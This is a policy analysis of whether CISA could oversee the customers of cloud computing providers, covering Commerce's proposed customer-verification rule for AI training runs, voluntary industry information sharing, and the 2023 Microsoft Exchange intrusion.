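# Could CISA oversee the customers of cloud computing providers?

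## What an overseer of cloud customers must do, and what CISA is

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defense agency of the United States and part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps private companies protect theirs, mostly through advice and shared information. Cloud providers are companies that rent out processing power, storage and networks over the internet. Since 2021 the US government has tried to make them identify their foreign customers, a duty that banks call "know your customer", or KYC, but it has not finished doing so. The need became more pressing once a customer with enough money could rent the processing power, or compute, to train a powerful AI model. CISA is a natural candidate to run such a regime because it already works with the cloud companies on security,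 but whether it could do so depends on what the job involves.

### Why governments want to know who rents compute

The older worry is that foreign hackers rent American servers and attack from them. Trump (2021) first called for customer verification in *Executive Order 13984*, on the grounds that these hackers switch to new infrastructure and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through the courts. Resellers make the problem worse, since a foreign company that buys American capacity and resells it may never ask its customers' names. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked the industry what information it collected before opening an account. Companies replied that they had no uniform practice, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment.

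AI added a second worry, because a rented cluster of chips can train a model that finds software flaws or automates parts of an attack. Renting also offered a way around export controls. The National Law Review article *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips, apparently could rent time on the same chips in other countries, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of top importers. Export law was poorly suited to stopping this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government had long advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

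These two worries call for different rules. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, while the developer of a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks. A duty that applied only to large rentals would miss the hacker, and a duty to identify every customer would make the few large training runs hard to find among millions of ordinary accounts.

### The job, step by step

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers and report those training large AI models (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). An overseer of this kind has to set a threshold, tell providers what to verify, receive and check their reports, investigate, and penalize violations. The proposal covers each of these tasks in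 enough detail to show how much work they involve.

Commerce would have providers report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but it left the technical definition of those models to later interpretive rules, which it would revise as the technology changed. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, had set an interim threshold of more than 10^26 operations of training on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about twelve days to reach that total. Any such threshold goes out of date quickly, and if a customer splits a training run between two providers, each may see a job below the threshold. Neither would then report it, and the overseer would have no figures to add together. So whoever sets the threshold needs permanent staff who understand how developers train models.

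The verification step is more like banking. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect:

- the full legal name, or for a business every name it trades under
- an address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction where it is registered
- the names of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent or exercises substantial control
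- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with dates and times

Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them after public comment as too burdensome and unnecessary for the purpose. Providers could check the rest with or without documents, so long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would need written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if they could not form that belief. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

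The proposal exempted American customers once the provider had established that they and all their owners were American. This exemption is probably its weakest point. A Delaware company with a foreign shareholder at 30 percent would be covered, but one with five foreign shareholders at 20 percent each could pass as American unless one of them had substantial control, a term the proposal asked the public to help define. Some commenters had already told Commerce that competent hackers would get past identity checks. That objection is stronger for a hacker with a stolen card than for a company that wants months of time on thousands of chips, because such a large customer signs contracts and pays large invoices, which give the provider far more to check.

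Two streams of paper would then reach the government. Each provider would certify its verification program every year, listing its foreign resellers and the accounts of foreign customers it had failed to verify, with the date on which it would shut them off. Separately, it would report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning about it. That report would carry the identity details above along with:

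- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of chip
- how the customer protects the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- any serious security breach involving weights or source code in the past four years

Providers could not avoid the duty by choosing not to learn the facts, since Commerce defined "knowledge" to include the willful avoidance of facts. The duty would also continue after the parties signed the contract. In one of the worked examples, a model starts out below the threshold, but the training changes and the company doing the training comes to expect that the model will cross it. The deal becomes reportable at that point. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits, which also makes the deal reportable.

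An overseer must do more than file these reports. Commerce gave itself the power to demand a provider's written program within ten days, to carry out compliance assessments whenever it judged the risk high enough, and to request audits. If an investigation found that a foreign person, or many people in one foreign country, were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, the Secretary of Commerce could also forbid providers to serve them or set conditions on their service, for up to a year at a time.

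Penalties would come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a provider that failed to report a $50 million compute contract could owe $100 million. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

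Under Commerce's proposal, a provider could also ask the Secretary to exempt it from the verification program if it ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (IaaS, for Infrastructure as a Service, is the legal term for rented computing). Such a program would list warning signs of misuse, detect them and respond, with a board or a senior manager in charge. Commerce would give credit for voluntarily helping law enforcement and for joining an industry consortium on detecting abuse. An exempt provider would still have to report a foreign customer's large AI training run. Overseeing the exemption is harder than the clerical work of checking whether forms are complete, because judging whether a company's detection of abuse is "sufficiently robust" takes people who know what abuse of a cloud service looks like from the inside.

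The caseload is hard to estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the number of affected companies between 25 and 1,837. The lower figure counts the core providers, and the higher one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which the bureau did not expect to be affected. A small, expert office could oversee 25 companies, but overseeing about 1,800 would require something closer to an inspectorate.

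### Who had the lead, and what became of the proposal

Commerce drafted the rules because Trump assigned it the task in a 2021 order, signed on his last full day in office. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose the rules within 180 days and delegated to the Secretary the emergency powers needed to carry them out. It gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a smaller role and did not mention CISA. Commerce had to consult DHS and other departments before it exempted a provider or cut off a foreign customer. DHS and the Attorney General also had to ask the industry how to increase information sharing and report to the president within 240 days. Their report was to consider the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law), which protects companies that share threat data with the government, and to recommend any further liability protection cloud providers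 might need.

This division, with Commerce regulating and DHS encouraging companies to talk, lasted into the next administration. The Cyber Policy Portal lists the cloud customer rule among the initiatives under Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, with Commerce again responsible. Commerce gave the work to its office that reviews foreign involvement in American communications technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) had taken on that review program only in 2022.

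Commerce took three years, rather than the 180 days it was given, to propose the rule. It published a preliminary notice in September 2021 and the full proposal in January 2024, and the comment period closed on April 29 of that year (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which contained the instruction behind the reports on AI training and the verification duties of foreign resellers, but he left his own 2021 order in place. The policy database AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, still classed the rule as proposed and not enacted, and no final version appears to have been published since. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that instead used export licenses to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips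 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

So the verification scheme has a legal basis and a detailed text, but nobody is running it. The legal basis also affects CISA's prospects, because the emergency powers belong to the president, who delegated them to Commerce and could in principle delegate them to another department. However, they cover only dealings with a foreign interest, so any agency that wanted to know about purely American customers would need a new law from Congress.

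### What CISA is

Congress created CISA with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act, which Trump signed in November 2018. The law turned an existing DHS directorate into an agency with three divisions and its own director, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Cybersecurity Division defends federal civilian networks, publishes warnings and helps organizations after a break-in. The Infrastructure Security Division deals with physical threats to places such as stadiums and industrial plants. For years it also ran a program that inspected chemical facilities, the closest CISA has come to being an ordinary regulator. The Emergency Communications Division helps police, fire and ambulance services talk to one another. CISA has also had units for regional operations, for relations with companies and for analyzing national risks. None of these is a licensing or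 sanctions office like those at Commerce.

CISA also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. The federal government divides this infrastructure into sixteen sectors, from dams to information technology, and gives each a lead agency. CISA leads the information technology sector on behalf of DHS, and in April 2024 Biden named its director the national coordinator for all sixteen. As sector lead, CISA meets with industry councils, assesses risks and passes on threat information. Cloud providers would therefore already have contacts at CISA, whereas Commerce would have had to build many of those relationships from nothing. But this role gives CISA no authority to demand a customer list.

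CISA's power to give orders covers federal civilian agencies. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, DHS can issue them compulsory instructions called binding operational directives, which CISA writes and administers. In November 2021, CISA used one to make agencies fix the software flaws listed in a catalog of those hackers were known to be exploiting, with a two-week deadline for recent flaws. It urged private companies to fix the flaws in the catalog too, but they were free not to. The directives also don't cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which run their own systems.

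CISA mostly advises companies, though Congress has added narrow exceptions, including a power to subpoena internet providers and a law requiring reports of cyber incidents. A company that has just suffered an embarrassing breach may call CISA because CISA cannot fine it. A customer-verification regime with penalties would put that willingness at risk.

DHS is also not inclined to write new rules. In its regulatory plan for fiscal year 2026, it counted 24 deregulatory actions that it had finalized or planned to finalize, and no new regulatory ones, under the Trump administration's order on cutting regulation. Another 19 actions were exempt from that order, and two had not yet been classified. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 and began rehiring in 2026.

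### Seven tests

Seven tests follow from the job and from the kind of agency CISA is. Each case from its record bears on some of them.

- Legal power over cloud providers: if a provider can decline to take part, the customers most worth knowing about will have a reason to choose that provider.
- Access to customer information: an overseer cannot assess a renter whose name, owners and source of payment stay in the provider's files.
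- Ability to finish a rule: Commerce had a legal basis and a complete draft, and without a final rule the draft bound nobody.
- Enforcement: verification costs providers money and sometimes customers, so a provider that expects no penalty will be tempted to skimp.
- Staff and money: a 15-day reporting deadline achieves little if nobody reads the reports.
- Safekeeping of records: a central file showing who is training which model, with payment details and login addresses, would be a prize for the very hackers whom the scheme targets.
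- Companies' cooperation: providers can watch how an account behaves and the government usually cannot, so an overseer will depend on what they volunteer as well as on what they must report.

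## Voluntary partnership: how CISA works with private companies

CISA should do best on the test of company cooperation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out most of the world's cloud computing, already tell it about attacks, mostly without any legal duty to do so. An overseer would ask these companies for their customers' names and finances, which they guard more closely, and could fine them for refusing. Whether they would keep sharing information with CISA after that depends on what they share now and why.

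### How sharing works under the 2015 law

The 2015 sharing law covers cyber threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, and measures that defend against attacks. An indicator might be the internet address of a server that controls malware, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, or a description of a flaw that hackers are using.

Suppose a cloud provider notices that one of its rented servers is sending out malware. Its analysts record the server's address and the malware's fingerprint, remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, and send the rest to DHS by web form, email or Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a feed that CISA runs. CISA passes these indicators on to other agencies and to companies connected to the feed, which load them into their own defenses. If everyone acts quickly, hundreds of companies can block a server within hours of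 its attack on one of them.

The provider gains little from this, because it has already seen the attack. It could also get into trouble in several ways, and Congress wrote a protection for each:

- A customer could sue because the company passed on data without permission. The law allows sharing for cybersecurity "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and tells courts to dismiss such suits if the company followed the prescribed steps.
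- Competitors who compare notes on attacks could face an antitrust case, so the law exempts these exchanges.
- Journalists or rivals could request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The law exempts shared indicators from such requests, and a company that shares them keeps its legal privilege.
- A regulator could read the file and open a case. The law forbids federal and state agencies to use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities.

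Lawyers tend to treat these protections as one package. When the law expired in 2025, a legal update on Mondaq warned that losing them might discourage companies from sharing information with each other as well as with the government.

The bar on regulatory use has two gaps that a provider's lawyer would notice. It covers only lawful activities, so a provider that had broken a verification rule probably could not rely on it. Agencies with authority over cybersecurity may also use shared indicators when they write or apply rules.

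The law's narrow scope is a bigger limit. In the working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the president, noted that the law's protections do not stop foreign lawsuits or override foreign privacy law, that courts have not fully tested them, and that few non-specialists understand them. It also found that the law gives companies too little reason to share anything except threat information. A customer's name, owners and bank details are not traces of an attack, and a company that rents ten thousand chips without attacking anyone produces no threat indicators. Congress did not design CISA's main channel for confidential information to collect the facts needed to oversee cloud customers.

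### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, just as the government shut down. On November 12 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The law expired again on January 30, and Trump signed a renewal on February 3, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The renewal was retroactive to September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley. Companies that had kept sharing information through the gap were therefore protected, but they couldn't have counted on that in October.

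The February renewal ran out on September 30, 2026, and a stopgap funding bill then extended the law into December (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). As of November 23, the law was due to expire on December 11 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026).

Hardly anyone in Congress objects to the sharing itself, but other disputes have held up the law's renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has long accused CISA of censorship over its past work on election misinformation. The House has tried to bypass him by putting a renewal through 2035 into its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations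 wrote to congressional leaders in November to support it. But the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. A vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the bill's total cost, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

It is hard to say how much sharing stopped during the lapses. Industry associations told the House that another lapse would put at risk Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software flaws. They were lobbying at the time, though they said the administration agreed. Under a compulsory reporting rule, companies could not legally stop reporting each time Congress missed a deadline, unless the law authorizing the rule also had an expiry date.

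### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that companies and government agencies could work on problems together, rather than only pass indicators through a feed. Its founding companies were Amazon Web Services, AT&T, CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant, Google Cloud, Lumen, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. The government members included the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. CISA has since added many members. Participating companies compare findings with government analysts in private chat channels and on calls, and both joining and contributing are voluntary.

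Its first major test came in December 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software built into thousands of products. Members shared what they were seeing, and CISA published a running list of affected products. In 2023 the group produced a plan for protecting the remote-access tools that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. A playbook on AI security incidents followed in January 2025. It describes what AI companies might tell CISA after an attack on their systems and what CISA would do with the information. Companies can follow it without saying who rents their computing power.

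Outsiders find it hard to judge the JCDC because its members' most useful discussions are private. In 2024 CISA's own committee of outside advisers urged it to be clearer about how it admits companies and to keep the group focused on operational work. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, raised a more basic problem at a congressional hearing in 2026. CISA was cutting its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which he said it needs to set up any sharing agreements, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026).

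CISA's leaders still rely on voluntary partnership. In a May 2026 speech, acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was prioritizing deeper coordination through the JCDC and new partnerships (MeriTalk, *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*). CISA's October 2026 strategy includes industry partnership in each of its three parts (ExecutiveGov, *From AI to 6G*), so the agency presumably does not plan to become a regulator of cloud companies.

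### What a pledge can do

CISA has also tried asking companies to change their behavior. In May 2024, at a security conference in San Francisco, 68 software makers signed its Secure by Design pledge, and more than 250 had signed by early 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were among the first. Each promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- getting more customers to use a second login step besides the password
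- shipping fewer products with default passwords
- reducing a whole class of software flaw
- getting customers to install security updates
- publishing a policy that lets researchers report flaws safely
- keeping accurate public records of flaws
- giving customers better evidence of break-ins

The pledge was not binding. Companies chose their own measures and reported their own progress, and CISA did not audit them, so no common figure exists for what the pledge achieved. It is also hard to attribute progress to the pledge. For example, Amazon Web Services began in 2024 to require a second login step for its customers' most powerful accounts, which the pledge called for, but it had announced that change in October 2023, seven months before anyone signed.

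Companies had their own reasons to do most of what was in the pledge, since more secure logins and fewer flaws please customers and reduce fraud. They have less reason to verify customers, because verification adds cost and delay and sometimes turns away a paying customer. A voluntary verification pledge would probably attract the providers that already check their customers but not those with the loosest checks, where customers with something to hide would go.

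### The advisory councils, closed in 2025 and replaced in 2026

Government and industry also need somewhere to discuss plans and weaknesses. From 2006 they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought officials together with owners of power grids, pipelines, telephone networks and other infrastructure. Federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, but CIPAC was exempt, so companies could describe their weaknesses without competitors or hackers listening.

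Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. DHS did not confirm until January 2026 that it was working on a replacement, and some industries pulled back in the meantime. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS could restore the legal protections. The industry was still free to share them, but it stopped without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. This is about the clearest evidence available of how companies respond when they lose confidentiality protections.

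On July 1, 2026, DHS issued a notice setting up CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's advisory role and legal protections and adds regional and cross-sector councils. It will govern these talks for at least two years, according to a commentary in CyberScoop.

The important change is that the director of CISA has the final say over who joins ANCHOR-CI, whereas industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC. FDD thinks this could let CISA assemble the right people faster in a crisis, but it wants the agency to publish its criteria and explain its choices, because companies share more when they trust the selection. The concern about trust would grow if CISA also regulated cloud companies, since it would be choosing which of them could advise it. ANCHOR-CI could still be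 useful to whoever runs a verification scheme. Cloud providers could explain privately how customers split up large jobs or use resellers, and officials could discuss a reporting threshold with them before proposing it.

### What the industry advised on customer verification

Cloud companies have already jointly advised the government on customer verification through the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which CISA helps to run. In December 2022 the White House asked NSTAC to study foreign hackers' use of American servers, while keeping to "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". Amazon and Broadcom led the work, and Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare and CISA had people on the subcommittee. The committee unanimously approved the report on September 26, 2023, at a meeting that a CISA official opened and a Microsoft executive chaired, according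 to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023).

The working draft concluded that making cloud providers verify foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse. Hock Tan of Broadcom, who presented the report, said a little more mildly that verification alone was not likely to do so. The argument was roughly that state-backed hackers, whom investigators care about most, are also best able to pass as Americans, using American addresses, phone numbers and network connections. If they can't open an account, they can break into someone else's. A rule aimed only at foreigners would give them another reason to pose as Americans and would increase demand for stolen identities. Others would move to providers abroad that don't cooperate with the United States.

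The draft also listed drawbacks. Europeans might see the scheme as a new form of American surveillance and switch to other providers. Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei could gain customers in emerging markets. People living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security police would learn their names.

NSTAC proposed starting with good practice instead. Many providers already compare a new customer's mailing address with the login location, cap how much computing power new customers can rent, and score accounts by trustworthiness. NSTAC wanted a joint task force of government and industry to turn these practices into a framework before Commerce issued any rules on collecting customer data. Commerce could then exempt providers that followed the framework. CISA would take part through the JCDC, where a working group with the NSA's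 industry center would analyze cases of abuse as they happened, work out what members could share about the culprit, and decide whether to act together. NSTAC also recommended widening the legal protections of the 2015 information-sharing law, including to cover information about victims.

Commerce took some of this advice. Its proposal, issued four months later in January 2024, offered an exemption to providers with strong programs against abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* notes that the proposal also invited ideas such as a consortium of providers. But verification remained the default, and Commerce did not wait for a task force.

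The advice against verification deserves somewhat less weight because the companies that would have paid for verification wrote it, and the White House had told them to stay within a voluntary model. There was also little evidence on either side. The draft acknowledges that the committee saw no rigorous study of the options and could not get data to compare cloud companies with banks. One government official who briefed the committee also had no data on whether verification would help.

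The more important limit is that NSTAC was answering a question about hackers. Its best arguments apply much less to a large renter of compute, which can't get the chips it needs by hijacking a stranger's small account, and whose contracts and invoices give the provider more to check. Such a customer could still hide behind an American front company, so the draft's point about foreigners posing as Americans would still apply, or it could take its business abroad.

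### Would companies stop confiding in a regulator?

The main argument against giving CISA this job is that it would lose companies' trust. According to NSTAC's draft, some smaller providers already avoid looking for abuse on their own networks because disrupting it may reveal a problem nobody had noticed and attract regulators, lawsuits and reporters.

Cloud providers would face this conflict directly. Today a provider that finds a hacker on its servers can call CISA and describe the account. If CISA also enforced customer verification, the same call might show that the provider had accepted a false name or skipped a check, since almost every useful tip about a bad customer would also be evidence of how that customer got in. The provider would have to discuss the penalty with its lawyer before calling, and that delay could matter a great deal in the first hours of an attack.

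One reply is that the law can limit how the government uses what companies volunteer. Congress did this in the 2015 sharing law, and it similarly restricted how regulators may use the compulsory incident reports under CIRCIA, a 2022 law. A verification statute could likewise forbid any penalty based on a voluntary tip. The oil and gas episode partly supports this reply, since it suggests that companies look closely at the exact protections offered. But it also shows that they withdraw quickly when a protection looks doubtful, and the 2015 law has lapsed twice in a little over a year.

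CISA could also put partnership and oversight in separate offices. It already employed chemical inspectors when it launched the JCDC in 2021, and the founding companies still joined. That is weak evidence, because the inspectors did not deal with cloud companies. American aviation offers a closer parallel. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that the program would work better if somebody else received the reports, and in 1976 it gave the task to NASA, which removes names before passing anything on. The program has since received well over a million reports. So the FAA, faced with much the same problem, did not think a separate office within the agency was enough.

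Another reply is that CISA has less to lose than it appears, because voluntary sharing has produced so little. The feed at the center of the 2015 law has struggled. According to The Washington Times (2024), a DHS inspector general report that year on CISA's threat-sharing program noted concerns from another government agency, which the report did not name. In 2025, ten years after Congress ordered DHS to build a way to receive threat information, the inspector general made only one recommendation, that CISA decide whether to keep the feed going after September 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025).

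This reply is fair about the feed but less informative about the JCDC, whose private calls no auditor has counted. It is strongest on customer identity, because companies don't volunteer who their large customers are and the 2015 law gives them no protection designed for doing so. As an overseer, CISA would therefore gain information it does not receive today but risk losing information it does. The loss matters more if the larger danger is hackers on rented servers, where tips are very useful, and the gain matters more if it is a few very large renters of compute, about whom CISA may never get a tip.

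Britain uses different bodies to help companies and to regulate them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns companies and helps them after attacks, but it cannot fine anyone. Since 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has overseen the security of cloud providers and can fine them up to £17 million. In September 2023 the two organisations signed an agreement under which the NCSC does not pass on what a victim tells it without the victim's consent, and the regulator considers a company's cooperation with the NCSC when it sets a fine.

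This addresses companies' reluctance to call for help better than separating advisers from enforcers within one agency could, because the people who answer cannot impose penalties. But it has not made companies forthcoming. A few months before signing their agreement, the two bodies publicly complained that organizations were still hiding attacks, which suggests that companies stay silent out of embarrassment and fear of lawsuits as well as fear of regulators. The British government has also moved partway toward mandatory reporting. A bill it introduced in November 2025 would require companies to report serious incidents to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time, while still leaving fines to bodies other than the NCSC.

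Trump's 2021 order similarly split the work on cloud customers between Commerce and DHS. But Britain does not require cloud providers to verify their customers, so its experience does not show whether providers would keep sharing information with an agency that advises them while another part of the same government demanded their customer lists.

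## CISA and the cloud companies: the 2023 Microsoft intrusion and after

In June 2023 Chinese hackers were reading the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's servers. CISA needed information about the intrusion that only Microsoft had, and it had no power to demand it. Microsoft eventually shared a good deal with CISA, but it decided when and how much. CISA has firmer influence over cloud companies through the security rules it sets for federal agencies, which are some of their largest customers.

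### How a stolen key opened the mailboxes

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that the provider signs digitally with a secret key. The mail system then admits anyone who presents a token with a valid signature, without asking for the password again. A thief who has the key can forge a token in any user's name and get in without a password.

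The fullest public account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). DHS convened the board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to study major breaches. The hackers, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key still worked.

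The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a second mistake made it work on business accounts too. At customers' request, Microsoft had supplied a single list of valid signing keys for both kinds of account. It did not properly update the software that checks tokens, so some applications, including email, did not distinguish between consumer and business keys. With the old key, the hackers could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

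The intruders were selective, breaking into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was then drafting the customer-verification rule. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how they had stolen the key but still did not know nine months later.

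The hackers also rented a server from an American hosting company, a tactic Trump's 2021 order had warned about. The government served legal papers on the company and had a copy of the server's disk by June 21, six days after the State Department first noticed something odd. The copy helped investigators find another compromised account. The ordinary legal route worked quickly once somebody knew where to look, but by then the hackers had been reading mail for more than a month. The Board published nothing about the name or payment details the hackers had given the hosting company, so it is hard to say whether an identity check would have stopped them.

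### Who noticed, and why the logs mattered

The State Department discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a Microsoft log called MailItemsAccessed, which records the applications that open messages in a mailbox. The alert went off when an unfamiliar application opened messages. It had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this one and contacted Microsoft on Friday, June 16.

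They could do this because the department paid for Microsoft's premium government license. Cheaper licenses did not include the log. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that Commerce was also a victim, Microsoft switched on the extra logging, but it had not collected the earlier records and could not supply them. Microsoft at first dated the theft from Commerce to June 21, but other audit logs later showed that the hackers had had access since June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same trouble checking Microsoft's account, because the British victims had no premium logs.

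Access to the log would not have been enough for most customers. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed it in detail because it is very large, and the State Department's alert drew on three years' experience of unusual mailbox activity. Still, neither a customer nor an overseer investigating that customer after the fact can analyze records that the provider never kept, so the record-keeping period in Commerce's proposal matters.

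### What CISA obtained from Microsoft

CISA staff were already at the State Department, looking for intruders at its request, and turned to the new problem at once. They tried to reproduce the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key, so they made their own tokens and copied the hackers' method of extracting email. They concluded that the method always left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Other agencies with the premium license then knew what to search for.

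Microsoft was slower to come forward. It had a long relationship with CISA and was a founding member of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, yet it put off contacting the agency because it did not know the cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA contacted Microsoft first, and Microsoft then gave it detailed briefings and limited access to its evidence about the hackers' servers. Microsoft's delay complicates the argument that companies confide in CISA because it cannot fine them. Fear of being wrong in public, or of what customers would think, can delay disclosure as much as fear of a fine.

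Information about customers was even harder to get. Microsoft knew who all the targets were, but the law and Microsoft's contracts limited what it could tell the government without the victims' consent. On July 10 it gave the FBI a list of affected accounts with the subscribers' details. Microsoft could not at first tell agencies which of their employees had had their personal accounts broken into, and it suggested that the government obtain a warrant. That delayed the agencies' help to their own staff, even though everyone involved wanted to help the victims.

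The difficulty would probably be greater if the customer were under suspicion. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public to give customer records to the government, unless the customer consents, there is an emergency, or officials have used a legal process such as a subpoena. The Act seems to cover companies that rent out compute. The 2015 sharing law overrides other statutes, but only for threat information. A provider that volunteered a list of its largest renters to CISA could therefore be breaking the law, and a voluntary scheme would have this problem even if every company were willing to take part.

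CISA did win something important by negotiation. On July 19, 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give customers the MailItemsAccessed log and more than 30 other kinds of log data without the premium license, and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. CISA had pressed for the change, which had reached the federal agencies by February 2024. Microsoft gave up a paid feature for all its customers, including private companies, without being ordered to. This is one of the best results CISA has had from a cloud company, but it took an embarrassing attack on a cabinet secretary to get it, and CISA sees the logs only if a customer shares them.

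### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, and CISA managed and paid for it. Eight officials and four members from outside government carried out the Microsoft review. They questioned 20 organizations, including Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their report is dated March 20, 2024.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Rival providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, used tokens where it could that it recorded in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no entry. Microsoft had also given an engineer from a company it had bought access to its network on a laptop that the same hackers had already compromised, and the hackers used that laptop to enter the network in 2021.

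The Board was particularly unhappy about a September 2023 blog post in which Microsoft said that the key had most likely leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, and it admitted this to the Board in November. It corrected the post only on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. At one point it told the Board that explaining how it was considering an update would reveal privileged legal advice.

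The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to subpoena documents or compel testimony. In 2023 DHS asked Congress to put the Board into law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so. The lack of subpoena power did little visible harm in the Microsoft review, since the Board described the company's cooperation as full. Microsoft also had strong reasons to cooperate, because officials were among the victims of the intrusion and it had a large federal business to protect. A small provider that rented chips to a front company would have less to lose by refusing.

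The Board had only recommendations to offer at the end, and several would have given CISA a larger role:

- CISA should ask the major providers that serve the government each year which safeguards they use, and publish the answers, including the names of companies that refused to give them.
- A task force led by CISA should agree a minimum standard for free logs, with providers keeping them for at least six months.
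- Providers should report suspected attacks by foreign states on their systems even where no rule requires it, and CISA and the White House budget office should consider writing that duty into contracts.

CISA does not appear to have published an annual review of this kind. Microsoft did make changes, under a security program it had announced before the Board's report. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited the company with significant effort to clear out old, weak technology. He had sat on the Board, so his praise carries some weight, but it is one member's impression, not an audit.

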